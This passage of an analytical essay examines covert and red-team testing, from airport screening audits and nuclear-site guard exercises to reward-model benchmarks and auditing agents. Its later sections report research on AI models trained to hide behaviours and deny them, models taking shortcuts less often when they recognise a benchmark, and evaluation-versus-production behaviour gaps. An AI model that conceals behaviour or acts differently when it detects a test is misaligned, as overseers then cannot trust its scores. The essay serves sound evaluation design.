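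New pictures can reveal a broader kind of familiarity, but only if they are as difficult as the old ones were at first, which screeners from another airport could check. With 2,000 pictures in its two libraries, the airport adds at least 200 a year. In the data of Riz à Porta and colleagues, miss rates for individual threat pictures had a standard deviation of 11 points, so the average for 200 new pictures would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, or 1.6 if all four views of an object were equally hard. The standard error for comparing two years' new pictures would be 1.1 to 2.2 points. If hit rates rose by 7 points on old pictures and by only 2 on new ones, the difference would therefore probably not be due to chance.

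TIP can also improve detection of some threats but not others. In experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for two rare letters, T and O. The researchers added displays that contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. When all the added targets were the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared more often in the added displays.

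Letters are much simpler than luggage, and practice with varied weapons may help screeners find other weapons. But if TIP works in a similar way, screeners could get better at finding the kinds of threat in the library but not other kinds. New pictures of the same kinds of threat would not reveal this problem, so the airport would also need audit cases with threats that the library doesn't cover.

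An airport could use a separate test to present items from outside its training system. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes an experiment in which 124 professional screeners judged 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. None of the items came from the airport's training system, but they all belonged to familiar categories, such as guns and knives. The test could therefore show whether skill carried over to new objects, but not whether it carried over to an entirely new kind of threat. Because half the images were harmless, the test could also measure false alarms, which the airport's TIP system could not.

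## Red-team exercises and covert tests: what secrecy and a live adversary add

A library of projected threats holds only the items somebody put into it. In covert tests like those at the European airport, the testers can bring something new, and the screeners find out only afterwards that it was a test. In a red-team exercise, people playing an adversary choose what the defenders must detect and can change it next time.

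Both arrangements make it harder to raise a score without improving the skill. People can't save their best effort for a test if they don't know when it is happening, or prepare for particular cases if they don't know what it contains. The software company could run such a test by asking an outsider to plant a fault of their own choosing in AI-written code and send it through the normal review queue. It would also need a way to stop that code from reaching customers if the reviewer approved it.

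These tests take a lot of work, so organisations run few of them. One tester's idea may also be much harder to catch than another's, which makes results from different years difficult to compare.

### Sixty-seven failures in 70 airport tests

The best-known covert tests became public through a leak. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), published by ABC News, reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 95% of trials. The investigators worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the department's internal auditor. The DHS also includes the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. Officials confirmed the result to CNN, whose article *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015)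 gives the count as 67 failures in 70 tests.

Screening therefore worked in 3 of 70 tests, or 4.3%. The usual approximate confidence interval is unsuitable so close to zero, because its lower limit would be negative. The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds two detection rates p from the binomial distribution:

- lower limit: P(3 or more detections in 70 tests) = 0.025, which gives p = 0.9%
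- upper limit: P(3 or fewer detections in 70 tests) = 0.025, which gives p = 12.0%

The 95% interval for the failure rate is 88.0% to 99.1%. Seventy tests were enough to show that screening usually failed against these testers. But the interval assumes the tests were independent, and would be wider if results clustered by airport or tester.

In testimony to Congress, the DHS inspector general's office attributed the failures to technology and procedures as well as human error (DHS OIG, 2015), so the figure is not a hit rate for screeners alone. It also can't be compared directly with the 79% that screeners achieved in covert tests at the European airport, because the testers, items and equipment all differed.

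TSA responded by giving its screening officers an eight-hour course. Suppose the inspector general had then repeated the same 70 tests to find out whether screening had improved, and the officers had caught 10 testers instead of 3. The detection rate would have more than tripled, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The officers would have had to catch 11 testers to bring that figure below the customary 5%.

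In practice, the rounds also differed from one another. Roth (2016), then inspector general, testified in *Frustrated Travelers* that there had been eight covert testing audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004, or roughly one every 18 months. DHS OIG (2019) reported that its four rounds since 2014 continued to reveal "persistent and troubling problems". This is good evidence that problems remained, but too little to establish a trend.

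A higher detection rate would also have had to be checked against the false-alarm rate. According to *How Not to Red Team* (2016), a Council on Foreign Relations blog post, the reforms and retraining of 2015 explain the longer queues of early 2016. Officers may have lowered their threshold for raising an alarm. Covert tests contain only faulty cases, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured in ordinary work.

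### When the people tested recognise the test

TSA also ran covert tests of its own, using staff at each airport. When it hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. TSA officials concluded that the earlier local results had probably overstated performance, and suspected that screeners had often recognised the tests. Officials at seven of ten airports told GAO that they struggled to find testers the screeners didn't know.

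TSA then set up headquarters teams to repeat some of the local teams' scenarios. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In all three six-month periods, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than the local teams, and the gap exceeded the limit TSA had set for trustworthy results. The teams' detection rates for checked baggage were close enough, perhaps because those screeners don't normally meet the tester.

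The auditors found that secrecy could break down. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint while they took place. At another, a screener told them that officers often knew about a test because officials used the same bag every time. Screeners passed every local test that the auditors watched but failed many of the headquarters tests.

Secrecy may not account for the whole gap. About 80 local teams built their own test items from written instructions, partly with materials they bought themselves, so some items were probably easier to find than others. The headquarters testers also had more training. The government keeps the size of the gap secret, so outsiders can't judge how much these differences matter.

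A separate TSA office, called Inspection, has adopted stricter rules, most of which a company could copy:

| Inspection's rule | Problem it addresses | Equivalent for code review |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the airport's security director only just before the first test | Advance warning | Tell only the people who can stop a faulty release |
| Test several checkpoints at once, then leave | Officers who have been through a test warn others | Plant all the faults within a day or two |
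| Keep testers away from airports they have tested recently | Officers recognise the tester | Change who writes the faults, and submit them like any other code |
| Exclude officers who have met the same test item before, under a rule fixed in advance | Familiarity, and convenient exclusions after the event | Record who has seen which fault, and settle the exclusions first |
| Choose airports at random and report confidence intervals | Unrepresentative or overconfident results | Choose reviewers at random and report the interval |

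Inspection ran 280 tests of one scenario in fiscal year 2016. With that many independent tests, the margin of error is at most about 6 percentage points, compared with 12 for 70 tests. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but only for that scenario.

Secrecy doesn't ensure that the tests cover the right threats either. TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios involving its expedited screening lanes, but of the 30 scenarios that local and headquarters teams used the following year, only one tested those lanes. Staff chose the scenarios mainly by their own judgement of which procedures officers tended to get wrong. The expedited lanes had a small test weight and perhaps a large inference weight, in the terms used earlier to explain score inflation.

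### What happened to the findings

A covert test can measure performance well and still teach very little. When screeners failed, TSA's testers had to record whether the cause was a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or a failure to treat the procedure as important. GAO found that headquarters testers chose the same cause for most of the failures its auditors watched, and the testers said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. A course based on these records could easily have addressed the wrong problem. GAO had already recommended in 2008 that TSA document the causes of failures.

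Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses, some unrelated to passenger screening, to a TSA-wide process for fixing them. Only one had closed by September 2018. It had taken two years, and it closed because another office had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, although TSA had taken interim measures against some of them. GAO told Congress in June 2019 that DHS had added deadlines for the main steps after GAO's criticism.

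Other results did lead to a change. An analysis of covert tests from several teams showed that officers had trouble interpreting certain X-ray images, so TSA tried new procedures for screening carry-on bags. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA introduced the procedures nationwide. The agency learned more from many failures with the same cause than it could have from the overall score.

### Guards who had seen the scenarios

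At the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes and stores parts for nuclear weapons, guards take part in live exercises against a simulated attack. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, examined an exercise of four scenarios held on 26 June 2003. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the scenarios, but they won all four.

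The site manager became suspicious and ordered an inquiry. Two of the guards taking part had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before. Both denied that this had influenced what they did or told others. But the inspectors also watched the simulations and found that certain early events would reveal which scenario was under way. Guards also told the inspectors that, after the first scenario, word had spread about the order of the remaining attacks.

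The inspector general called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them. The evidence doesn't establish that advance knowledge turned two wins into four, because the simulations may have been too pessimistic. Live exercises are partly meant to check the simulations, but once the guards had seen the scenarios, this one could no longer show whether the simulations were wrong or the guards had benefited from a preview.

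Even an untainted result would have been imprecise. Four wins in four independent scenarios give an exact 95% confidence interval of 40% to 100% for the long-run share of wins. Each live test at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000, so 70 of them would have cost $3.5 million to $6 million.

Several current and former guards told the inspectors that managers had passed on details of exercises since the mid-1980s. They also said managers replaced less prepared guards with better ones and kept extra guards on standby. These practices would raise the score by changing who was tested, without improving the normal shift. The inspectors found the accounts credible but had no documents to support them. Two accused employees denied revealing anything and said instead that training concentrated on the site's most vulnerable areas, which were also the most likely targets in an exercise. Someone who saw only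 the training could easily mistake this for a leak.

The security contractor, Wackenhut, both helped plan the tests and took them, and the results could affect its fee. The inspector general asked the department to reconsider whether one company should do both.

Nearly nine years later, a written test leaked at the same site. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) reports that an inspector found a copy in a guard's patrol vehicle the night before guards were due to take the test. Federal inspectors had sent it to the site's contractor to check its accuracy. A guard supervisor got it and circulated it as a set of job-knowledge questions, and other supervisors passed it on with the answers. The guards' employer insisted that nobody had meant to cheat, which the inspector general found hard to believe.

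The federal inspectors found the leak in time and rewrote the test. They had involved the contractor because federal officials at such sites often didn't know enough about the details to check the questions themselves. A company with one expert on aircraft maintenance software would have the same problem if that expert also trained the reviewers. It might have to pay an outside specialist to check the sealed cases.

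### European banks: the attack first, the replay afterwards

European financial regulators schedule testing and teaching separately. In threat-led penetration testing, a bank hires attackers who imitate real criminals or hostile states and try to break into its live systems. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) introduces its current guidance for such tests. TIBER stands for threat intelligence-based ethical red-teaming.

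The binding rules come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on the security of financial firms' computer systems, and from a more detailed regulation that has applied since 8 July 2025. TIBER-EU is not law. Firms that regulators select must carry out a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site. The ECB is the responsible authority for the largest banks in the euro area.

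1. **Preparation.** A small control team inside the bank works out which functions are critical and arranges the test. It doesn't tell the defenders, the staff who normally watch for intrusions.
2. **Testing.** The attackers choose scenarios based on current threats and carry them out. The defenders respond as they would to any real attack, if they notice it.
3. **Closure.** The control team tells the defenders about the test. Attackers and defenders then replay it together, a step known as purple teaming because it brings the red team and the defending blue team together.

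Outsourcing Today's *Testing required by the EU Digital Operational Resilience Regulation (DORA)* notes that the ECB's guide also requires confidentiality and separate teams throughout. The replay used to be optional in many tests but is now compulsory. According to doratlpt.pages.dev, an unofficial guide to the rules, it must take place within ten weeks of the end of the attack and is a formal phase of the test, not just a debriefing.

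The defenders' records are complete before the attackers explain what they did, so they cover only what the defenders noticed without help. The replay can then be as detailed as the defenders like without inflating the measurement. It turns the attack into practice material, much as the company moves a used case from its sealed bank to its practice bank, so the next test needs a new scenario.

The arrangement is a weak way to track progress. Suppose the defenders notice the intruders after nine days in one test and after four days in the next, three years later. The defenders may have become quicker, or the second team of attackers may have been clumsier. Attackers also adapt, so if the bank fixes every weakness it learnt about in the first replay, the second team will look for others and may do just as well. An unchanged result against a new team can therefore hide an improvement. The bank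 could check by repeating a few steps of the old attack separately, but by then the defenders would have practised on those steps.

### Simulated phishing: when failing the test is the lesson

Many employers reverse this priority and teach staff as soon as they fail. They send fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords or install harmful software. An employee who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake, so each email is both a covert test and a short lesson for those who fail it.

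*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The researchers randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, each of which came in a general version and a version adapted to the email.

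The average click rate in the four trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between emails and months, training multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.905, with a 95% interval of 0.863 to 0.950. The study was large enough to show a real but small effect.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for the email that was easiest to spot, while 30.8% fell for the hardest. If an employer sent the hardest email in January and the easiest in June, its failure rate would fall by 29 percentage points even if nobody learned anything. That drop is 17 times the effect of the training. Ho and colleagues could separate the effect of the training from that of the email because they sent the same emails to trained and untrained staff, and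 divided each group into four subgroups that received the emails in different orders. On the hardest email, the control group clicked 31.0% of the time and the trained groups between 29.9% and 32.0%.

An employer without a control group would be misled by comparing staff who had seen the lesson with staff who hadn't, because only people who click see the lesson, and they were probably more likely to click in the first place. The same problem affects one of the study's more alarming results. Among staff who received the static pages, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking on a later email. The lessons may have done harm, but people can complete several only if they keep clicking. Staff who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had received one without finishing it, but they may have been more careful to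 begin with.

The lesson also reached only the staff who clicked, about 10% in a typical month. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed only 24% of them.

Passing one test was weak evidence that an employee would pass the next. About 10% of employees had failed at least one test after the first month and 56% after the eighth, including hundreds who had passed the first seven. An employee who never opened the message also passed, whereas a code reviewer has to give a verdict. The failure rate didn't include false alarms, such as deleting a genuine message from the payroll office.

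Ho and colleagues also discuss earlier trials, in which such training again had little or no benefit. Lain and colleagues studied 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that staff who received the lessons failed more often than those who didn't. In a later, smaller study, the same team found that lessons worked no better than emails warning of consequences for future failures. Reminding people that phishing exists may therefore account for most of the benefit, by making them more suspicious of every message.

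### Trust, fairness and delayed lessons

Staff may resent an employer that secretly tries to catch them out. In some interview studies of phishing tests, employees welcomed the chance to practise, but other research found stress and fatigue from constant warnings. Employees at UC San Diego Health knew that the tests took place but not when, and had been assured that their results would not affect their employment. The company could likewise announce the programme and keep only the dates and the cases secret.

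Covert tests are also easier to keep secret when failing them has milder consequences. Under American law, a screener who fails one must stop doing that task until they complete further training, which gives colleagues a reason to warn one another. TSA has tried to give managers a reason to prevent leaks. Since fiscal year 2018, the performance reviews of airport security directors have covered how closely their local test results match those of the headquarters teams, so a director who allows leaks will have a high local detection rate but a large gap between the two sets of results.

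People who fail a test often complain that it was unfairly hard. The auditors who tested TSA in 2015 had no specialised background or training, the inspector general told Congress, yet HuffPost's report on the results noted that TSA has described red-team testers as "super terrorists" who push its people and technology to the limit. That description does fit some other red teams. An expert who spends a week devising the most obscure fault possible can show that such a fault would get through, but not how many ordinary faults reviewers miss. The company needs to tell its testers which of these it wants to find out.

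The difficulty of the planted faults is a bigger problem when measuring individuals than when measuring groups. If the company plants 30 faults among 40 reviewers, at least ten reviewers will get none, and one may miss a fault that nobody else would have found either. Such results can't justify a decision about one person's job.

The remaining objection is that a secret test withholds help from people who have just shown they need it. Most of the programmes described here only delay that help. TSA's inspectors can review the result with the officers straight after a test because the inspectors then leave the airport, and the banks' defenders get their replay within ten weeks. At UC San Diego Health, the control group went without lessons for eight months and did 1.7 points worse. A delay could do more harm in code review if the missed fault is dangerous and common. In that case the company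 can immediately add an automatic check or a second reviewer without revealing which code was the test.

Small covert tests are most useful for finding large gaps. Suppose the company's reviewers catch 85% of seeded faults in the announced test but only 18 of 30 in a covert one. The exact interval for the covert hit rate is 41% to 77%, which is wide but entirely below 85%. The company would have good reason to doubt that the announced score reflects how reviewers perform in everyday work. It would still have to find out whether the covert faults were harder, the reviewers were less careful, or training had inflated the announced score.

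## AI overseers trained on the tests that grade them

A company can save a copy of an AI overseer before a test and go back to it as often as it likes, whereas a planted fault is new to a human reviewer only once. This allows a cleaner experiment on the effects of practice than anyone can run on pilots or airport screeners. But an AI overseer can memorise far more of a test than a person, and it may have been exposed to the test before the company bought the overseer.

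An AI judge, such as the company's AI code overseer, is a language model instructed to assess another system's work. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. An auditing agent questions another model over many steps to check whether it has a harmful tendency. Developers grade all three on cases with known answers and can train them on the same cases.

### What changes when the overseer is a model

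A model that trains on 500 cases enough times can reproduce them almost word for word, while a human reviewer who reads them remembers a few. Reviewers also usually know whether they have seen a test, but a developer who collects training text from the web in bulk may include a published test without noticing.

Tuning is also much faster, which lets a team try so many versions of an overseer's instructions that the best score can be due in large part to luck.

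However, the company can always go back to the copy of the AI overseer it saved before training, whereas it can't make Reviewer A forget two debriefings and a remedial course.

### Copies of a test in the training data

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, a study for the machine learning conference ICML, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) examined how often a model has to see a test before its score rises. They trained small language models from scratch on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

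Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. The researchers then reworded some problems but kept the numbers, and changed only the numbers, and therefore the answers, in others. On both versions the contaminated models did no better than the uncontaminated ones, solving at most 0.04% of the problems. This drop was much larger than the 14 points that the student pilots in California lost when they got new data.

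That result probably exaggerates what would happen to a modern overseer. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and none of the models could solve problems they hadn't already seen, so they had no real skill for practice to improve. A capable model that trains on seeded faults can learn something about faults as well as memorise the cases.

A further experiment shows that results on a leaked test can worsen while the skill it measures improves. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the models extra training on MATH's separate practice problems, then measured error by how low a probability each model assigned to the correct solutions. The extra training reduced error on the test for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it, but increased error for models that had seen more than 10. On problems with new numbers, however, it reduced error in 14 of 17 conditions.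 The contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorised, and their results on the leaked test mainly reflected the forgetting.

The study also suggests checking for memorisation by making a model choose its words more randomly. When the researchers raised this randomness from zero to a common setting, scores roughly halved for lightly contaminated models but fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. A single wrong word can stop a model from reciting the rest of a long memorised solution. The drop was smaller for short solutions, so the check would probably work poorly on an overseer that answers only "sound" or "faulty", and better on one that has to explain the fault.

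Other ways to check afterwards whether a model was exposed to a test are unreliable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) exposed models to a random half of each benchmark's questions and tested whether ten detection methods could distinguish that half from the other. As the title indicates, detection can fail. The company is better off keeping a record of everything it trains its overseer on and asking the original model's supplier for a similar record.

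### Reward models that had seen the benchmark

Contamination has already affected a widely used test of AI overseers. *RewardBench* (2024) gives reward models pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts how often they score the better answer higher. The paper introducing the test warned that some models might have trained on the older tests that RewardBench drew from.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the RewardBench team told the Skywork developers that about 5,000 prompts from one source of their training data might also appear in the benchmark. The developers removed the overlapping material, which reduced their data from 80,000 pairs of answers to 77,000, and retrained their models. Other developers had used similar data sets to train several of the benchmark's top-ranking models.

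Surprisingly, the Skywork models performed better after the removal. This may be because the two data sets shared prompts but not necessarily answers. A model trained on a test prompt with different answers gains less than one trained on the test's own answers, and may even learn the wrong preference if the two data sets disagree about what makes an answer good. So we can't tell from an overlap of 5,000 prompts whether a score is inflated, or by how much. But the overlap does mean that the benchmark compared models trained on different amounts of the test.

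Test makers can try to leave out contaminated models. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes contamination as a problem for many reward-model benchmarks and excludes models known to have trained on similar data. This works only if developers disclose which data they trained on.

New prompts are a stronger remedy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* (2025) from unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. They also checked that the prompts did not overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models. Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original *RewardBench*.

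The new test is also harder, so those 20 points can't all be attributed to inflation in the old scores. A reward model now has to pick the one right answer out of four instead of two. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a single wrong one 90% of the time. If its comparisons with three wrong answers were independent, it would pick the right one 0.9³ = 73% of the time. They are not quite independent, because all three involve the same right answer. Allowing for this with the bell curves behind d′ gives about 78%. The change of format alone would therefore lower this model's score by 12 to 17 points. To estimate the contamination, the test makers would have to compare scores on old and new prompts of equal difficulty in the same format.

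Malik and colleagues planned to publish the new data, and they present the benchmark partly as a target for developers to improve against. Its prompts will therefore not stay unseen, and somebody will have to replace them, as with other benchmarks. They also found that the reward model with the highest score was not always the best for training another model, and that results could be much worse if the two models came from different families. So even a high score on unseen prompts doesn't show that an overseer will do well in a particular job.

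### Training one copy and leaving its twin alone

Because the company can copy its AI overseer, it can find out directly what practice does to the score:

1. It saves two identical copies of the overseer, with the same instructions, tools and settings.
2. It trains one copy on the practice bank and leaves its twin untrained.
3. If it tries several ways of training, it picks the best one on practice cases.
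4. It runs both copies on the practised cases, on new cases from the same families, and on sealed families that neither copy has seen.

The hit rates might look like this:

| Faulty cases | Untrained twin | Trained copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised cases | 60% | 96% | 36 points |
| New cases from practised families | 60% | 82% | 22 points |
| Sealed families | 60% | 69% | 9 points |

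The 9 points gained on sealed families are transfer, because the trained copy could not have learnt anything specific to those families. It gained another 13 points on new cases from families it had practised. It may have done so by learning real features of those faults or by learning how the generator plants them. The last 14 points appear only on cases it had already seen and probably come from memory.

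With human reviewers, the company had to consider that its audit cases might be harder than the ordinary ones. Here the twin's scores show how hard each set is for an overseer without the training. This comparison is more exact than one between trained and untrained people, because the twins differ only in what happened after the company copied them.

The comparison is also fairly precise, because both copies judge the same cases. Suppose the sealed families contain 400 faulty cases. The trained copy catches 60 faults that its twin misses, and misses 24 that its twin catches, which puts it ahead by 36 cases, or 9 points. The standard error of this difference is

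√((0.15 + 0.06 − 0.09²) / 400) = 0.022

where 0.15 and 0.06 are the shares of cases on which the copies disagree in each direction. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 13 points. If the cases come from 40 families of ten, however, and the differences between the copies have a correlation of 0.2 within each family, the interval widens to about 2 to 16 points.

As with human reviewers, the company also has to compare false-alarm rates, because the trained copy may simply flag more code.

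Training also involves chance, such as the order of the cases, so a second run could give a different result. The company should train several copies if it can afford to. It may also want to train another copy on the same amount of unrelated code, because any further training can change a model.

The experiment can't show what happened before the company made the copies. If the original model had already seen the sealed cases on the web, both copies would have inflated scores, and the difference between them might look small because neither had much room to improve.

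An experiment at OpenAI followed much the same plan but trained models to behave well rather than to catch faults. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations to both train and measure traits such as truthfulness and caution. They made these conversations 5% of one model's training and trained a second model on only the standard material, using the same amount of computing.

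On held-out conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.607 and the second 0.406. The researchers then tested both models on 53 evaluations that others had built independently. The first model did better on 44 of them, and its average advantage over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

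The evaluations measure different things on different scales, so the 11-point gap between the two gains is not an estimate of inflation. But the improvement clearly extended beyond the researchers' own conversations. In another trial, they left out all conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations. Leaving out those subjects is like holding out a whole type of fault. The company would have to use its own twins to find out whether practice in finding faults would transfer as well.

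### AuditBench and its development models

Testing an auditing agent takes more elaborate cases, because each case is a language model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, for example, and others favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on conversations that demonstrated it and two on invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for one of each pair and a stronger method for the other.

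The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigates a target model, makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers compared 13 tool configurations and ran the agent 16 times on every target with each configuration.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which writes many text openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. This difference is much too large to come from picking the luckiest of 13 configurations, but most of it came from models trained on documents. On those, the agent with the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall average therefore implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations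 and given the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

An average over these 56 models therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose to build them. If they had trained three-quarters of the models on documents instead of half, the best tool would have scored about 71% without any improvement in the tool or the agent.

The researchers also used twelve of the models to develop the tools, trying out designs and choosing thresholds on them. These twelve cover six of the 14 behaviours, each planted in both ways, with only the weaker concealment training. They appear to count in the headline results as well. For one of the six behaviours, deferring to users even when they are wrong, the paper reports results out of 64 runs, which is 16 runs on each of the four models with that behaviour, including the two used for development. The paper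 gives no separate average for the other 44 models.

How much could this matter? The best tool raised success by 22.5 points on average over 56 models. If it had raised success by 50 points on the 12 development models, the gain on the other 44 would be

(56 × 22.5 − 12 × 50) / 44 = 15 points

The true effect is probably smaller for this tool, because it worked nearly as well on the document-trained models with stronger concealment training. The researchers used none of those models for development, although some had the same behaviours as the models they did use.

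The results are harder to interpret for tools that read a model's internal activity, several of which needed careful tuning. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points. The researchers could have fitted the tools too closely to the development models, which all had the weaker training, or the stronger training could have made models harder to audit. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking only at models with the weaker training and comparing each tool's gain on the six development behaviours with its gain on the other eight. The paper charts the results for every model, so at least a rough comparison is possible.

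The researchers tuned the tools by quickly checking whether their output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, because full investigations took too many resources to repeat for every design. Some tools that passed these checks did not help the agent. It often failed to use them, followed a false lead, or saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Success on part of the task did not reliably predict success on the whole task, which can also be true for people who train in simulators.

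### What publication does to AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues released the 56 models, their training data, the programs that generated them and the auditing agent, so other researchers can check the results and test new tools on the same targets. But the release also makes the benchmark a weaker measure of future agents, because their training data may include the paper and its list of 14 behaviours.

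An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random without looking at the target. It would succeed in 10/14, or 71%, of cases, more than the best tool achieved through investigation. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a model that had read the paper might find the listed behaviours more plausible than others and include them among its guesses.

The scoring makes the problem worse, because an agent loses no points for nine wrong guesses if its tenth is right. Every target also has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model.

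The generating programs may remain useful for longer than the models. A tester could use them to plant new behaviours, keep those secret, and add some models with no hidden behaviour. But new behaviours would not be enough if the tester planted them all in the same way. Document-trained and conversation-trained models differ greatly, which suggests also reserving one method of building the models for testing.

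In the first version, about 11% of the training pairs for the stronger concealment method contained an error that taught the models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message. A scan found this behaviour in 2,240 transcripts, all but five of them from models trained with that method. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An agent trained on the faulty versions could have learnt to spot tampered models by this behaviour, and would have lost that advantage on any model built differently.

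### Catching the same fault every time

An AI judge may catch a fault in one run and miss it in the next, or miss it after someone renames a variable. A single run of the test doesn't show this inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same reasoning. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

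The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their calculated rate of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each averaged 85.8%.

A large drop is unavoidable when one error in 16 tries counts as failure. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because a model often fails the same question repeatedly. The variants were about as hard as the originals, so the drop doesn't suggest that the models had memorised the originals. Kelly and colleagues did not train any model on the questions, so their study doesn't show what such training would do. They have kept 432 of the 544 questions private, so someone could still test this.

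The single-run hit rate is still the right figure for predicting how many faults the company's overseer will miss. Consistency matters more if the AI system that writes the code repeats a mistake in slightly different programs, because a single miss then lets the mistake through.

Variants are also useful in the twin experiment. If the trained copy catches 96% of practised faults but only 75% of their close variants, while its twin catches 60% of both, the trained copy has partly memorised the originals. The twin is needed because variants that look equivalent may not be equally hard. In one question family in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered it wrongly in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three questions combined.

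### When a model recognises the test

A held-out measure can also become less accurate without anyone training on it. Models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If an overseer checks code more carefully when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it does its everyday work.

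Some early evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they tended to take improper shortcuts. When the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the newer model's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results, which came from a few days' work, tentative. The comparison also used only one task, chosen because it had been revealing before.

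Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model may do badly on a test only because it misunderstands what the test is about.

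Both studies looked at models doing tasks, not overseers checking the work of others, so the size and even the direction of the effect on an overseer's score are unknown.

This complicates the twin experiment, because the trained copy may learn from the practice bank what a test case looks like. The sealed cases come from different families, but the same people probably wrote them in the same format. Some of the trained copy's 9-point lead could then come from recognising the test and what it is for, which would not help it in ordinary work.

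To check, the company can replay a month of ordinary code through both copies with a few seeded faults added. A test with such rare faults took too long for human reviewers, but AI overseers work much faster, so the company can replay several months to collect more faults. Some of the ordinary code will contain real faults that nobody has found, so a person should check anything either copy flags before counting it as a false alarm. If the seeded faults are as hard to find as those in the sealed bank, and the trained copy leads its twin by 9 points on the bank but by only 2 in the replayed work, most of its advantage depends on being in a test.

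## A design that keeps training and measurement apart

An airline can grade a pilot before training begins, although it can't save a copy of the pilot, as a company can with an AI overseer. Two kinds of airline programme grade pilots first, and a company could organise its code reviewers in much the same way.

### Grading pilots before they practise

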